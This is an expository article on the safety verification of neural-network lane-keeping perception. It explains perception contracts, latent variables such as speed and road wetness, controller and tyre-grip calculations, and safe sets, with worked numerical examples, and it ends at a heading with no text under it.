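# Hidden driving conditions in the safety verification of vehicle perception: speed, heading and road wetness

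## What does a driving system perceive, and what stays hidden from its perception?

Many modern cars can keep themselves in their lane. A camera photographs the road ahead, a neural network estimates from each picture where the car is relative to the lane, and a control program steers accordingly. Safety verification means trying to prove mathematically that such a system will keep the car in its lane. The network makes mistakes, and whether a mistake is dangerous depends partly on conditions that the network does not output, such as the car's speed or the wetness of the road. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) call these conditions latent variables.

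### The loop from camera to road

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, describe a lane-keeping car, a small electric Polaris in a simulator, as a chain of four functions. The sensor s turns the state of the car x (its position and orientation on the map) and the environmental conditions e (lighting, road surface, type of lane markings) into an image. The perception network h turns the image into a few numbers. The controller g turns those numbers into a steering command. The dynamics f, which stand for the physics of the car, turn the present state and the command into the next state. Put together:

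x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( s( x(t), e ) ) ) )

The new state determines the next image, and this closed loop repeats twenty times per simulated second. An error in one frame moves the car, so the next image shows a slightly different scene.

The network in this example is LaneNet, an open-source lane detector. It marks the pixels that belong to lane markings, and further software fits a curve to each marking and converts the curves to a view from above. Out come two numbers. The cross-track error d is the sideways distance between the car and the centre of its lane. The heading error ψ is the angle between the direction of the lane and the direction of the car. A standard control rule, the Stanley controller, then computes the steering angle δ:

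δ = ψ + arctan(K·d / v)

Here v is the forward speed and K is a constant, 0.45 in the 2023 experiments. The rule caps the result at the steering limit of 0.61 radians, about 35°. For a car travelling parallel to the lane at 2.8 metres per second, half a metre off centre, the rule gives a steering angle of 4.6°.

For the dynamics both papers use a textbook "bicycle" model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. With y for the sideways position on the map, θ for the map heading, L for the distance between the axles and ΔT for the time step of 0.05 seconds, the two equations that matter for lane keeping are:

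y′ = y + v·sin(θ + δ)·ΔT

θ′ = θ + v·(sin δ / L)·ΔT

Speed appears in the controller and in both of these equations. Friction appears nowhere.

### Percepts, latent variables and what a proof needs

A percept is a quantity that perception is meant to report, and here the percepts are d and ψ. A percept's ground truth is its real value, and its estimate is the value the network outputs. If the car is 0.5 metres off centre but LaneNet outputs 0.3, the controller steers by 2.8° instead of the correct 4.6°.

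A latent variable is a quantity that affects what happens to the car but is not among the percepts. In an example from *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), the car's state consists of its pose, velocity, heading relative to the lane and cross-track error. If the controller needs only the cross-track error, a perfect observer would drop the other quantities, so they would be latent. A variable is therefore latent relative to a list of percepts, and speed would stop being latent if it were added to the list.

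Astorga and colleagues do not use the term "latent variable" quite consistently. Their formal list for the lane-keeping car contains only x, y and θ, the car's position and heading on the map. Speed is a constant 2.8 metres per second, or in some experiments any value from 2.5 to 3.0, and wetness is absent. Later in the paper, they give speed and wetness as examples of latent variables. The looser usage is the one that matters for safety, and the definition covers both usages.

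The safety condition is short:

|d| ≤ W/2

W is the lane width, 4 metres in the experiments, so the car must stay within 2 metres of the centre line. Speed, wetness and lighting do not appear in the condition. Astorga and colleagues define safety in terms of percepts and the controller's own memory, so they can set the same requirement for different environments. The requirement is lenient because, in the 2021 description, the car's position is the centre of its front axle, so a car with |d| at exactly 2 metres has half its front end in the next lane.

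Nobody can write exact equations for a real car on a real road, so verifiers use an environment model, a simplified description of the car's physics and surroundings that must allow everything the real ones can do. Every real starting situation must have a counterpart in the model with the same percept values, and every step the real environment takes must have a matching step in the model. The model may allow more than reality does. It may also omit a latent variable if it compensates for the omission. For example, Astorga and colleagues mention a model that has no variable for wetness but allows the car to skid by any amount up to some limit.

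The bicycle model in their experiments cannot represent such a skid, because its front axle always moves in the direction the front wheels point. A proof based on the model therefore applies to a wet road only while the tyres grip. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish abstract guarantees, which concern a model, from operational guarantees, which concern the deployed system. Only assumptions connect the two. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that researchers often underspecify those about sensing and perception.

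The proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. If |d| ≤ 2 is an invariant, the car is safe. Checking this state by state is impractical, so verifiers look for an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it remains true after any number of steps.

The lane condition on its own is not inductive. A car 1.99 metres from the centre that points outwards at 45° satisfies |d| ≤ 2. The wheels can turn back by only 35°, so they still point 10° outwards. At 2.8 metres per second, the front axle moves another 2.4 centimetres outwards in the next step, which takes the car out of its lane. An inductive proof has to cover every state that satisfies the condition, including this one, which the car may never reach in practice.

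The remedy is to include heading in the condition. Astorga and colleagues use V = √(d² + ψ²) to measure how far the car is from being centred and aligned, though the measure is crude because it adds squared metres to squared radians. They require that V not increase from one step to the next, except that when V is below a threshold ρ, it may rise as far as ρ. The car starts with |d| at most 1.2 metres and |ψ| at most 15°, so V starts at no more than 1.23. They try thresholds of 0 and 1. With either, if every step meets the condition, V never exceeds 1.23, so |d| stays below 1.23 metres, comfortably inside the lane.

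### How conditions hide

A single sharp frame does not reveal the car's speed. Two successive frames would contain some information about it, but LaneNet processes one at a time, and Astorga and colleagues leave sequences of frames to future work. The car can get its speed from other sensors. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) reports that most modern vehicles have wheel encoders, satellite positioning and an inertial measurement unit.

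Some verification benchmarks give the controller the true speed. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) sets out to verify an emergency-braking benchmark in which a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from the camera frame, and the controller also receives the true speed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arrangement for a toy car that has to climb a hill. In these systems, speed is hidden only from the camera. Real speed sensors are somewhat less accurate than this assumes. A wheel encoder measures how fast the wheel turns, which matches the car's speed only while the tyre is not slipping, so its speed measurement gets worse on slippery roads.

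The map heading θ is latent in the 2023 model because LaneNet has no compass, but the controller needs only the heading relative to the lane, ψ, which is a percept. On a straight road along the map's x-axis, ψ = −θ and d = −y, so knowing the percepts exactly would also give two of the three latent variables, θ and y. The third, the distance travelled along the road, has no effect on lane keeping in this model.

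Road wetness is harder to perceive. It affects driving by lowering the friction coefficient, which is the largest force a tyre can pass to the road divided by the load it carries. Ojala explains that a car can generally observe this limit only when its tyres reach it. A gentle correction that needs a sideways force of a tenth of the load works about equally well whether the coefficient is 0.9 or 0.4, and the sensor readings hardly differ. Engineers have tried to infer friction earlier, from the slight slip of a tyre under light forces, but Ojala reports that such estimates tend to be noisy and can be wrong when the surface changes. A car therefore usually has to infer wetness or grip, and it has little evidence for either during calm driving.

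Lighting is visible, since it affects every pixel, but LaneNet outputs no number for it. It can still cause large errors in the numbers that a network does output. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested TaxiNet, a Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways, and found that it got the heading right in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. In the scheme of Astorga and colleagues, the real environment must include lighting as a latent variable because the image depends on it. Their environment model can omit lighting because the model assumes perfect perception and contains no images.

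### Why verifiers look past the network

One approach would be to verify the network on its own, by proving that its estimate is close to the ground truth for every image. Tools for proving properties of neural networks are compared in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that each task consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit. One kind of task is to determine whether any change to a given picture of a handwritten digit, up to a certain size, can alter the classification. If none can, the network is locally robust around that picture. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

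A robust network can still be wrong. A lane detector passes the robustness test if it reports that the car is 0.3 metres off centre when the true distance is 0.5 metres, as long as it gives the same answer for every slight variation of the image. Proving the detector accurate would require an input condition that covers all the images a camera can take when the car is half a metre off centre and parallel to the lane. That set includes images with fresh paint, worn paint, tree shadows, low sun and raindrops on the lens. Nobody knows how to define it in terms of pixels, and Astorga and colleagues think it impossible. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still treats formal specifications for perception-based systems as an open challenge. Watson and colleagues raise a separate problem, that network verification generally scales only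 to networks of modest size. Even with unlimited computing power, the specification would still be missing.

The requirement on the whole car, by contrast, can be stated in one line, so verifiers ask which perception errors the rest of the control loop can tolerate. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats the estimate as the ground truth plus an error term. Given a bound on that term, the proof requires only the controller and the dynamics, not images. Hsieh and colleagues add that such an analysis can overlook an occasional bad frame because physical motion is smooth. At 2.8 metres per second, the car travels only 14 centimetres between frames.

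Watson and colleagues group existing work by what it uses in place of the missing specification. Some researchers model the sensor, with equations or with a learned image generator. Others write contracts that define which errors perception may make. A third group builds probabilistic abstractions, which are tables of how often the network outputs each estimate in each true state. None of these approaches proves that real camera images behave as assumed. Akinwande and colleagues, who use an image generator, state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces.

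### Conditions that change the image, the car's response, or both

The closed-loop equation has a gap because the environmental conditions e appear only inside the sensor function s. Hsieh and colleagues count pavement moisture among these conditions, together with lighting and texture, so in their equation moisture can change the picture but not how the car moves. Peper and colleagues also let the environment affect only sensing. In the braking benchmark, lighting and weather alter the camera frame and can spoil the distance estimate, but full braking always slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second.

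For lighting this is the right treatment, since dusk darkens the image and leaves the tyres alone. Worn tyres are the reverse: they reduce grip and leave no trace in the picture. Speed might seem to belong with worn tyres, but Geng and colleagues point out that camera images may blur at high speed, so it can act on both sides. Wetness certainly does, because a wet road reflects light differently and also offers less friction. To describe it, e has to enter the dynamics too:

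x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( s( x(t), e ) ) ), e )

For simplicity, Watson and colleagues present their method as if the environment changed only the sensor and the network, but they note that the controller and the dynamics may change as well.

The extra e changes what evidence a verifier has to collect. For lighting, the verifier only has to measure how large the perception errors get in the dark, because the analysis of the car's motion still holds. With worn tyres, the error measurements still hold, but the verifier has to redo the motion analysis. A wet road requires both new error measurements and a new motion analysis, and the verifier has to consider them together because the larger errors may occur on the same stretch of road where the car responds worst.

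## Why can the same perception error be harmless at low speed and dangerous at high speed?

A car in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road is close to the middle lane and pointing towards it, so it should steer right. LaneNet detects only three of the road's four lines, and its output places the car in the left lane of a two-lane road. The car therefore keeps its heading. Astorga and colleagues report that this misreading preserves their invariant at a lower speed but breaks it at a higher one. They give neither the two speeds nor LaneNet's numerical output, and their only explanation is that the invariant is a complex function. However, the car's equations are short enough to work out by hand how speed can make the difference.

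### How speed enters the equations

On a straight road, y is the car's distance to the left of the lane centre and θ the angle by which it points to the left; d and ψ are the same quantities with the sign reversed. The controller acts on the values that perception reports, marked here with hats, so the Stanley rule becomes:

δ = ψ̂ + arctan(K·d̂ / v)

Negative steering angles turn the car right. The bicycle model is kinematic, which means that it describes motion without forces.

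Suppose first that the steering angle is fixed. Putting the two equations of the bicycle model into V² = y² + θ² and multiplying out gives, with V′ for the value of V one step later:

V′² − V² = 2·vΔT·[ y·sin(θ + δ) + θ·sin δ / L ] + (vΔT)²·[ sin²(θ + δ) + sin²δ / L² ]

The product vΔT is the distance the car covers in one step, 12.5 centimetres at 2.5 metres per second and 15 centimetres at 3.0. Its square is small, so the first bracket normally decides whether V rises or falls, and the first bracket does not contain v. With its wheels at a given angle, a faster car simply gets further along the same curve in each step. If the curve leads to the lane centre, the car approaches the centre sooner, and if it leads away, the car departs sooner. To a first approximation, speed cannot turn one case into the other. (The second bracket is never negative, so extra speed does a little harm, but this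 matters only when the first bracket is almost zero.)

However, the steering rule divides the reported offset by the speed v, so the same offset produces a smaller steering angle when the car goes faster.

This example illustrates the mechanism and is not a result from the paper, but it uses the constants of the 2023 experiments: K = 0.45 per second, L = 1.75 metres, ΔT = 0.05 seconds and ρ = 1. The car is 1.2 metres left of centre and points a further 0.1 radians (5.7°) to the left, so d = −1.2, ψ = −0.1 and V = √(1.44 + 0.01) = 1.2042. Perception roughly halves the offset and misses the angle, reporting d̂ = −0.58 and ψ̂ = 0. The steering angle at speed v is therefore arctan(−0.261 / v). Because V is already above ρ, any increase in V violates the invariant.

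| | 2.5 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle δ | −0.1040 rad (6.0° right) | −0.0868 rad (5.0° right) |
| Direction of the front axle, θ + δ | −0.0040 rad (0.2° right) | +0.0132 rad (0.8° left) |
| New offset y′ | 1.1995 m | 1.2020 m |
| New heading θ′ | 0.0926 rad | 0.0926 rad |
| New V (start: 1.2042) | 1.2031 | 1.2055 |

At 2.5 metres per second, the wheels turn just far enough to cancel the car's leftward angle, and the car edges inwards. At 3.0 metres per second, they turn about three quarters of a degree too little, and the car edges outwards. The same reading of the same situation therefore satisfies the invariant at the lower speed and violates it at the higher one, with the crossover at about 2.7 metres per second.

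Swapping the steering angles confirms that the steering is responsible. If the car drives at 3.0 metres per second with the steering angle from the 2.5 column, V falls to 1.2029, slightly lower than at the slower speed. If it drives at 2.5 metres per second with the angle from the 3.0 column, V rises to 1.2053.

It may seem perverse to have a rule that steers less when the car is faster. The reason becomes clear from the sideways speed of the front axle, which for small angles is about

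K·d̂ + v·(ψ̂ − ψ)

with positive values meaning left. If both percepts are right, the second term vanishes, and the car closes its offset at a rate of 45% per second whatever its speed. (In the example, correct readings would bring V down to 1.176 at either speed.) Without the division, a fast car would swing across the lane much more violently than a slow one. Kigotho, Rife and Wassaf, in *Lane-Keeping Safety and Time Correlation of Navigation Errors*, likewise scale the gains of their lane-keeping controller with speed, to keep the car from overshooting its path when it drives fast.

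An error in the distance changes only the formula's first term, so it pushes the car sideways about equally hard at any speed, but an error in the angle enters the second term, where it is multiplied by speed. In the example, the reported offset moves the car towards the centre at 0.26 metres per second, while the missed angle moves it outwards at 0.1·v. The outward movement is larger once v exceeds 2.6 metres per second. V starts to rise at a slightly higher speed, 2.7 metres per second, because it also includes the heading, which is improving.

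### A second route, and how much a violation matters

The three-lane car keeps its heading, which suggests a steering angle near zero. With straight wheels, a car that points outwards moves outwards at every speed, so the mechanism just described would not apply. The threshold ρ provides another mechanism. When V is below ρ, it can rise as far as ρ without violating the invariant, so the size of the rise matters, and it grows with speed.

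If a car starts 0.982 metres left of centre, again pointing 0.1 radians outwards, and perception reports that it is centred and aligned, V is initially 0.987. One step later, V is 0.999 at 2.5 metres per second, which the invariant allows, and 1.002 at 3.0 metres per second, which it does not. For these two speeds and this heading, the verdict differs only if the car starts within a particular strip 2.5 millimetres wide. A larger difference in speed would widen the strip. Either route could account for the published case.

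The car can break the invariant and still be well inside the lane. In the first example, its front axle is still 0.8 metres from the boundary after the bad step. If perception keeps outputting the same wrong values at 3.0 metres per second, V peaks at 1.2059 after two steps and is back below its starting value after four, because even five degrees of steering gradually turns the car. The proof still fails, because it requires every step to preserve the invariant.

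A modest change in speed also seems to affect the result for few images. Astorga and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions and checked whether all the training images in each region preserved the invariant with ρ = 1. Thirty regions passed at a constant 2.8 metres per second, and 30 passed when the check covered every speed from 2.5 to 3.0. This count is coarse because it misses additional failures in regions that already fail. It still suggests that, within this range, speed changes the result only for readings the controller could barely tolerate anyway, but real cars have a much wider range of speeds.

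### Errors that last

If perception misses a 5° heading for a single frame, a car travelling at 2.8 metres per second drifts 1.2 centimetres before the next frame arrives. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it drifts 13 centimetres, still tolerable in most lanes. Errors that persist from frame to frame, such as a missing lane line, are more serious.

The size of a lasting error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Kigotho and colleagues criticise earlier work, including some of their own, for comparing sensor errors directly with the dimensions of the lane and the vehicle. A sensor error affects the car's position through the controller and the motion of the car, which can shrink or amplify it. They simulated 1,000 drives along a straight road, through a tight bend of 10 metres' radius and out again, with sensor errors that took about ten seconds to fade. The heading sensor had a standard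 error of 2°. The car's actual heading was off by only 0.45° on the straight and 0.97° in the steady part of the bend, but by 6.45° at the transition between the two, about three times the sensor's error.

The Stanley rule also corrects the car's heading on a straight road, at a price. Suppose perception permanently misreports the heading by a small angle e. The car drifts sideways until the distance term in the rule cancels the error. From then on it drives parallel to the lane, but off centre by

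|d| = v·tan(e) / K

With K = 0.45, a lasting error of 1° puts the car 11 centimetres off centre at 2.8 metres per second and 1.16 metres off centre at 30 metres per second. A larger K for motorway driving would reduce the offset but also make the steering more abrupt and more sensitive to errors in the estimated distance.

Misreading a bend is worse still. A car that treats a bend of radius R as a straight road is about s²/(2R) off the lane centre after s metres, so the distance it drifts in a given time grows with the square of its speed. Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020), in *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, take the sharpest turning rate for Michigan roads at 30 metres per second to be 0.05 radians per second, which gives a radius of 600 metres. A car that drives straight on for one second in such a bend ends up 8 centimetres off centre at 10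 metres per second and 75 centimetres off at 30.

Errors in the estimated shape of the road can be large compared with the space available. Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025), in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, estimated the centre line of a track from images taken by a real miniature car. In the worst case the estimate was 29 centimetres out, or 58% of the 50 centimetres between the centre line and the edge. To allow for such errors, their method generates several road shapes that are all compatible with the images and chooses steering that would keep the car on the road for every one. In simulation on a narrower track, where the edge was 25 centimetres from the centre, planning for ten shapes instead of one cut the largest deviation from 22.6 to 17.6 centimetres. On another simulated track, planning for five shapes reduced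 the average speed by less than 2%. The method has no formal guarantee, and the simulated controller was given the car's exact position.

A car on a highway goes about twenty times as fast as the miniature car used by Trisovic and colleagues, so a given error in curvature displaces it some 400 times as far in the same time. A highway camera may well estimate the road much more accurately than the miniature car does, and Trisovic and colleagues consider it adequate to treat the estimated road as exact on well-marked highways, where errors are small relative to the width of the road. But that comparison doesn't account for speed.

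### Grip at highway speed

The kinematic model cannot be relied on at high speed, because it assumes the car can turn as sharply as its wheels are pointed. If a car's heading is off by 5°, the Stanley rule corrects it by turning the wheels 5°. For a car with 1.75 metres between the axles, this takes a gentle sideways acceleration of 0.45 metres per second squared at 3 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, the same correction would take 45 metres per second squared, or 4.6 times the acceleration of gravity. On a flat road, tyres with a friction coefficient μ can supply at most μ times the acceleration of gravity, unless airflow presses the car down.

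A rough calculation shows what the tyres can do. A car with heading error θ moves sideways at v·sin θ. If the tyres devote all their grip to stopping this movement, the car needs a sideways distance of

(v·sin θ)² / (2·μ·g)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Tripling the speed multiplies the distance by nine, and halving the friction doubles it.

The table applies this to a heading error of 5° and a margin of 0.9 metres, Liu and colleagues' limit for the car's offset. The friction coefficients, 0.7 for good grip and 0.3 for poor grip, are assumed; real values vary with the surface, tyres and water depth. "Time to spare" is how long the car can continue in the wrong direction before it must start to correct. The last column gives the largest heading error from which the car could recover within the margin if it reacted at once.

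| Speed | μ | Distance needed | Time to spare | Largest recoverable heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.7 | 0.06 m | 0.97 s | 20.6° |
| 10 m/s | 0.3 | 0.13 m | 0.88 s | 13.3° |
| 30 m/s | 0.7 | 0.50 m | 0.15 s | 6.7° |
| 30 m/s | 0.3 | 1.16 m | none | 4.4° |

Suppose that perception reports a heading error of zero when the real one is 5°. At twenty frames per second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second on the slippery surface can still stay within its margin after 17 such frames. At 30 metres per second with good grip, it can do so after only three. At 30 metres per second on the slippery surface, it overruns its margin even if perception corrects itself immediately. The highest speed at which the car could still recover on that surface is about 26 metres per second, or 95 km/h.

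Grip makes little difference at the lower speed, where the time to spare falls only from 0.97 to 0.88 seconds. At the higher speed, grip determines whether recovery is possible. A test on a dry road, or a slow test on a wet one, could easily miss the dangerous combination of high speed and a wet road.

The calculation treats the car as a point on a straight, flat road. It assumes that the full sideways force acts immediately, although steering and tyres take time to build it up, and that no grip is used for braking. A real car therefore needs more room than the table shows.

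Bends increase the danger because following the road also uses grip. At 30 metres per second, the 600-metre bend requires a sideways acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, which is about a fifth of what the tyres can supply with μ = 0.7 and half with μ = 0.3. For a car drifting towards the outside of the bend, the distance needed rises from 0.50 to 0.64 metres with good grip and from 1.16 to 2.37 metres with poor grip.

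### Safe sets and the cost of delay

The last column of the table is a slice of a controlled invariant set, or safe set, which contains all the states from which some choice of steering can keep the car within its limits forever, however the road varies within assumed bounds. The invariant of Astorga and colleagues applies to one steering rule, whereas no rule can guarantee safety from a state outside the largest safe set. When the set shrinks, a smaller perception error is enough to push the car out of it. In the rough calculation, tripling the speed cuts the permitted heading to about a third at every offset, and going from good to poor grip cuts it by another third.

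More careful studies use better models of the car, or a specific controller. Kashani and Danielson (2023), in *Data-Driven Invariant Set for Nonlinear Systems with application to Command Governors*, simulated a lane-keeping controller tuned for 20 metres per second. At that speed it brings the car to its target position with almost no overshoot, but at 27 metres per second, they report, it overshoots and oscillates. The car left the road several times in a series of manoeuvres that included overtaking with a change from 20 to 27 metres per second after five seconds.

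The controller received the car's exact position and heading throughout, so perception errors did not cause the oscillation. The role of speed is less clear. In the simulation's version of the kinematic bicycle model, every rate of change is proportional to speed, so a controller that reacts instantly would take the car to a fixed target along the same curve at 27 metres per second as at 20, only sooner. The oscillation must therefore have another cause, such as a lag between measurement and steering, during which a faster car travels farther. Kashani and Danielson do not discuss the cause or compare the sizes of the safe sets at the two speeds.

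The paper's remedy is a command governor, a program that adjusts the target position before passing it to the controller, so that the car stays within a safe set computed from driving data. The car still left the road a few times with a governor based on a cruder estimate of the set, but the paper reports no departures with the governor based on its own method.

Researchers who put lane-keeping controllers into actual vehicles found a noticeable delay between a steering command and its effect, caused by the car's internal communication or by its actuators. Liu and colleagues include this delay in their model of a car travelling at 30 metres per second, and set it to one second, which is severe. The model also includes tyre forces. The car must stay within 0.9 metres of the lane centre and within 0.05 radians (2.9°) of the lane direction, and its sideways speed and turning rate are also limited.

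Under these conditions the safe set is empty unless the controller knows the road's curvature at least 0.8 seconds ahead, meaning that no controller without that preview can guarantee that the car stays within its limits, even if it starts perfectly centred. A steering command takes effect after one second. If the controller has no preview at all, an unforeseen bend can change the car's angle to the lane by 0.05 radians in that time, which is the entire allowance.

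Liu and colleagues also tested two supervisors, programs that override any steering command that would take the car out of its safe set. The first used a safe set computed as if there were no delay, and the car exceeded a limit after 4.9 seconds. The second used the safe set for the true delay and preview, and the car stayed within all its limits.

The preview has to come from a map or a forward-looking camera, so it places a demand on perception that grows with speed. At 30 metres per second, 0.8 seconds is 24 metres of road. A camera that sees 24 metres of lane would give a car at 10 metres per second a preview of 2.4 seconds. If rain or low sun halves the visible stretch, the slower car still has 1.2 seconds, while the faster one has 0.4 seconds and, in this model, no guarantee. But the study covers only one speed, so it does not show how much preview a slower car would need.

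### Fast corners with only a camera

Lee (2026), in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, combines fast driving, tight bends and a neural network for perception. A camera is the only sensor for lane keeping, and the network estimates the car's offset and heading from its images. The controller also needs the rates at which both are changing. The network does not estimate these rates, so they are latent variables here, and a Kalman filter infers them by comparing successive readings with the predictions of a model of the car.

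In that model, unlike the kinematic one, speed changes how the car responds to a given steering angle. The tyres damp sideways movement in inverse proportion to speed, so a faster car takes longer to settle after a disturbance. The disturbance from a bend of given curvature includes a term that grows with the square of the speed.

The controller reserves part of the permitted range of sideways speed and turning rate for bends and estimation errors, and plans only within what remains. Lee computed this remainder for two speeds, 20.0 and 21.1 metres per second, each with a lower and a higher limit on road curvature. The remainder was largest at the lower speed with the lower curvature limit. This agrees with the rough calculation, although the speeds differ by less than 6%.

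Lee then ran the system in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, at a constant 20 metres per second on two tracks the network had not seen in training. To make perception worse, he altered each offset and heading reading by a random percentage up to a chosen noise level. He repeated the drives with three friction coefficients. The table shows the lowest noise level at which the car failed to stay in its lane for a full lap.

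| Friction coefficient | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The car tolerates less noise when it has less grip, as expected, but the differences are small and seem to come from single laps. The car's low tolerance for noise overall is more striking. At a noise level of 2%, a true offset of 50 centimetres becomes a reading between 49 and 51. One likely reason for the low tolerance is that the filter infers rates of change, and the curvature of the road, from small differences between successive readings, which even slight noise can distort.

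The friction coefficients do not carry over to real roads. The sharpest bend of track A has a radius of about 17 metres, so a car taking it at 20 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of about 2.4 times gravity. Ordinary tyres with a coefficient of 1.0 would provide less than half of that, so the simulated car must have had far more grip than its coefficient would give on a real road. Every drive took place at the same speed, so the laps provide evidence about noise and grip, while the effect of speed appears only in the computed sets.

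## How can a proof cover conditions that perception never reports?

A rule about LaneNet's errors can only compare the reported distance and angle with their true values, so it cannot include speed or grip. Astorga and colleagues instead accept a reading only if it is safe under every hidden condition the car could be in at that moment. They call this rule a perception contract.

### The formula and its hidden "for all"

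A perception contract PC(p, p̂) is a condition on the ground truth p and the estimate p̂. For the lane-keeping car, p is the pair (d, ψ) and p̂ the pair (d̂, ψ̂). The condition counts as a contract only if the following formula is valid (∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies", and the notation is slightly simplified):

[ PC(p, p̂) ∧ Inv(p, c, ℓ, s) ∧ T(s, p̂, s′, c′) ] ⇒ Inv(p, c′, ℓ, s′)

Inv is the invariant, ℓ is the latent variables of the environment model, s is the controller's memory, and c is its latest command. T describes how the controller's program, given memory s and reading p̂, can change its memory to s′ and issue the command c′. If the estimate is acceptable, the invariant holds now, and the controller responds to the estimate with a new command, then the invariant must still hold with that command in place. The invariant concerns p, although the controller acts on p̂.

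"Valid" means true for every combination of values the variables can take, and this is where the "for all" sits. Since ℓ does not occur in PC, the same requirement can take this form:

PC(p, p̂) ⇒ for all ℓ, s, c, s′ and c′: [ Inv(p, c, ℓ, s) ∧ T(s, p̂, s′, c′) ⇒ Inv(p, c′, ℓ, s′) ]

The contract excludes the pair (p, p̂) if even one latent value allowed by the invariant leads to a violation of the invariant. If an invariant limited the car to 10 metres per second on wet roads, for example, the check would skip faster driving in the wet, but the environment model would then have to stay within that limit.

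For the lane-keeping car, the controller has no memory, T is the Stanley rule, and the invariant concerns V, the measure of how far the car is from being centred and aligned. The official latent variables x, y and θ give the "for all" almost nothing to do, since on a straight road the percepts already fix the two that matter. The speed v does the work, although Astorga and colleagues treat it as a parameter of the model:

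PC(d, ψ, d̂, ψ̂) ⇒ for all v from 2.5 to 3.0: V after the next step ≤ max(V now, ρ)

Suppose that perception entirely misses the angle of the car from the earlier calculation, which is 1.2 metres left of centre and points a further 5.7° to the left. With the constants from the experiments, the reported offset must be at least 0.53 metres to keep V from rising when the car drives at 2.5 metres per second, and at least 0.64 metres when it drives at 3.0 metres per second. A contract for the whole speed range must therefore require at least 0.64 metres. This excludes a report of 0.58 metres even at 2.5 metres per second, where the report would do no harm.

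### From the model to the road

The formula is about an environment model. To apply the result to a real road, Astorga and colleagues need a simulation relation, which formally expresses the requirement that the model allow everything the real environment can do. The relation pairs real states with model states that have the same percept values. Every real starting state must have a partner, and the partner must be able to match every real move.

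Their main theorem is that the real system is safe if such a relation exists, if the invariant guarantees safety in the model under perfect perception, and if the real perception system satisfies the contract in every state the car can reach. The proof goes through a drive step by step and shows that the real state always has a partner in the model that satisfies the invariant.

The claim holds at the start because the real starting state has a partner among the model's starting states, all of which satisfy the invariant. In the controller's step, the camera takes a picture, the network outputs p̂, and by assumption p and p̂ satisfy the contract. The partner state has the same p and satisfies the invariant, so the formula applies to it, and the invariant still holds after the controller's new command. The proof doesn't require knowing the partner's latent values, because the formula covers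 every value the invariant allows.

Next the environment updates and the car moves. The model can match this move, and the invariant still holds afterward because it is inductive. Perception plays no part in this half of the step, so the proof for perfect perception covers it. The claim therefore holds for the new state, and the argument repeats. Safety depends only on the percepts and the controller's memory, which the real system and the model share, so the real car is safe too.

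Miao and colleagues split the definition of a contract into correctness, which requires that acceptable readings preserve the invariant, and conformance, which requires that the network's readings be acceptable. A mathematical proof can establish correctness, but conformance can only be tested, because nobody can list all the images a camera might take.

Their own experiment shows how much depends on conformance. They built a program that takes each reading, works out which true states could have produced it, and makes the car respond to the riskiest of them. They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. Without the program, all 45 drives in rain and fog ended in a collision or a lane departure, although the same drives were safe with perfect perception. The program prevented these failures in 33 of the drives. In the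 other 12, according to the logs, the true state was sometimes missing from the program's set of possible states. The theorem behind the program assumes that this never happens, but it happened 8.8% of the time on previously unseen data.

### Skids without water

A bounded skid can stand in for wetness in the environment model. The bicycle model would need one extra term:

y′ = y + v·sin(θ + δ)·ΔT + w, where |w| ≤ w_max

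The sideways slip w can take any value up to the limit w_max in every step. If rain makes the real car slide 8 millimetres in some step, the model can match the move as long as w_max is at least 8 millimetres. Wet leaves or a gust of wind are covered in the same way, and the verifier never has to work out how water depth, tyre wear and temperature combine to produce a slide. (A fuller version would also let the skid rotate the car.)

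The proof is cautious because it has to hold even if the worst slip occurs in every step. The following illustration uses the constants of the 2023 experiments. The same car as before is 1.2 metres left of centre, pointing outwards and moving at 2.8 metres per second, and perception again misses the angle. Without skids, V does not rise if perception reports an offset of at least 0.60 metres. If the car may slide up to 1 centimetre per step, or 20 centimetres per second, the reported offset has to be at least 1.03 metres. A report of 0.8 metres then violates the contract on every road, including dry ones where the car never slides.

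At a limit of about 2.8 centimetres per step, V can rise in this state even if both readings are perfect. The method then cannot be applied, because it assumes a system that is safe under perfect perception. A verifier could recover some margin by making the limit depend on the steering angle, since gentle steering rarely makes a car slide, but would then have to justify a limit for each angle instead of just one.

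Astorga and colleagues did not run an experiment with bounded skidding, and none of their experiments varies the wetness of the road.

### Finding a contract by counterexample

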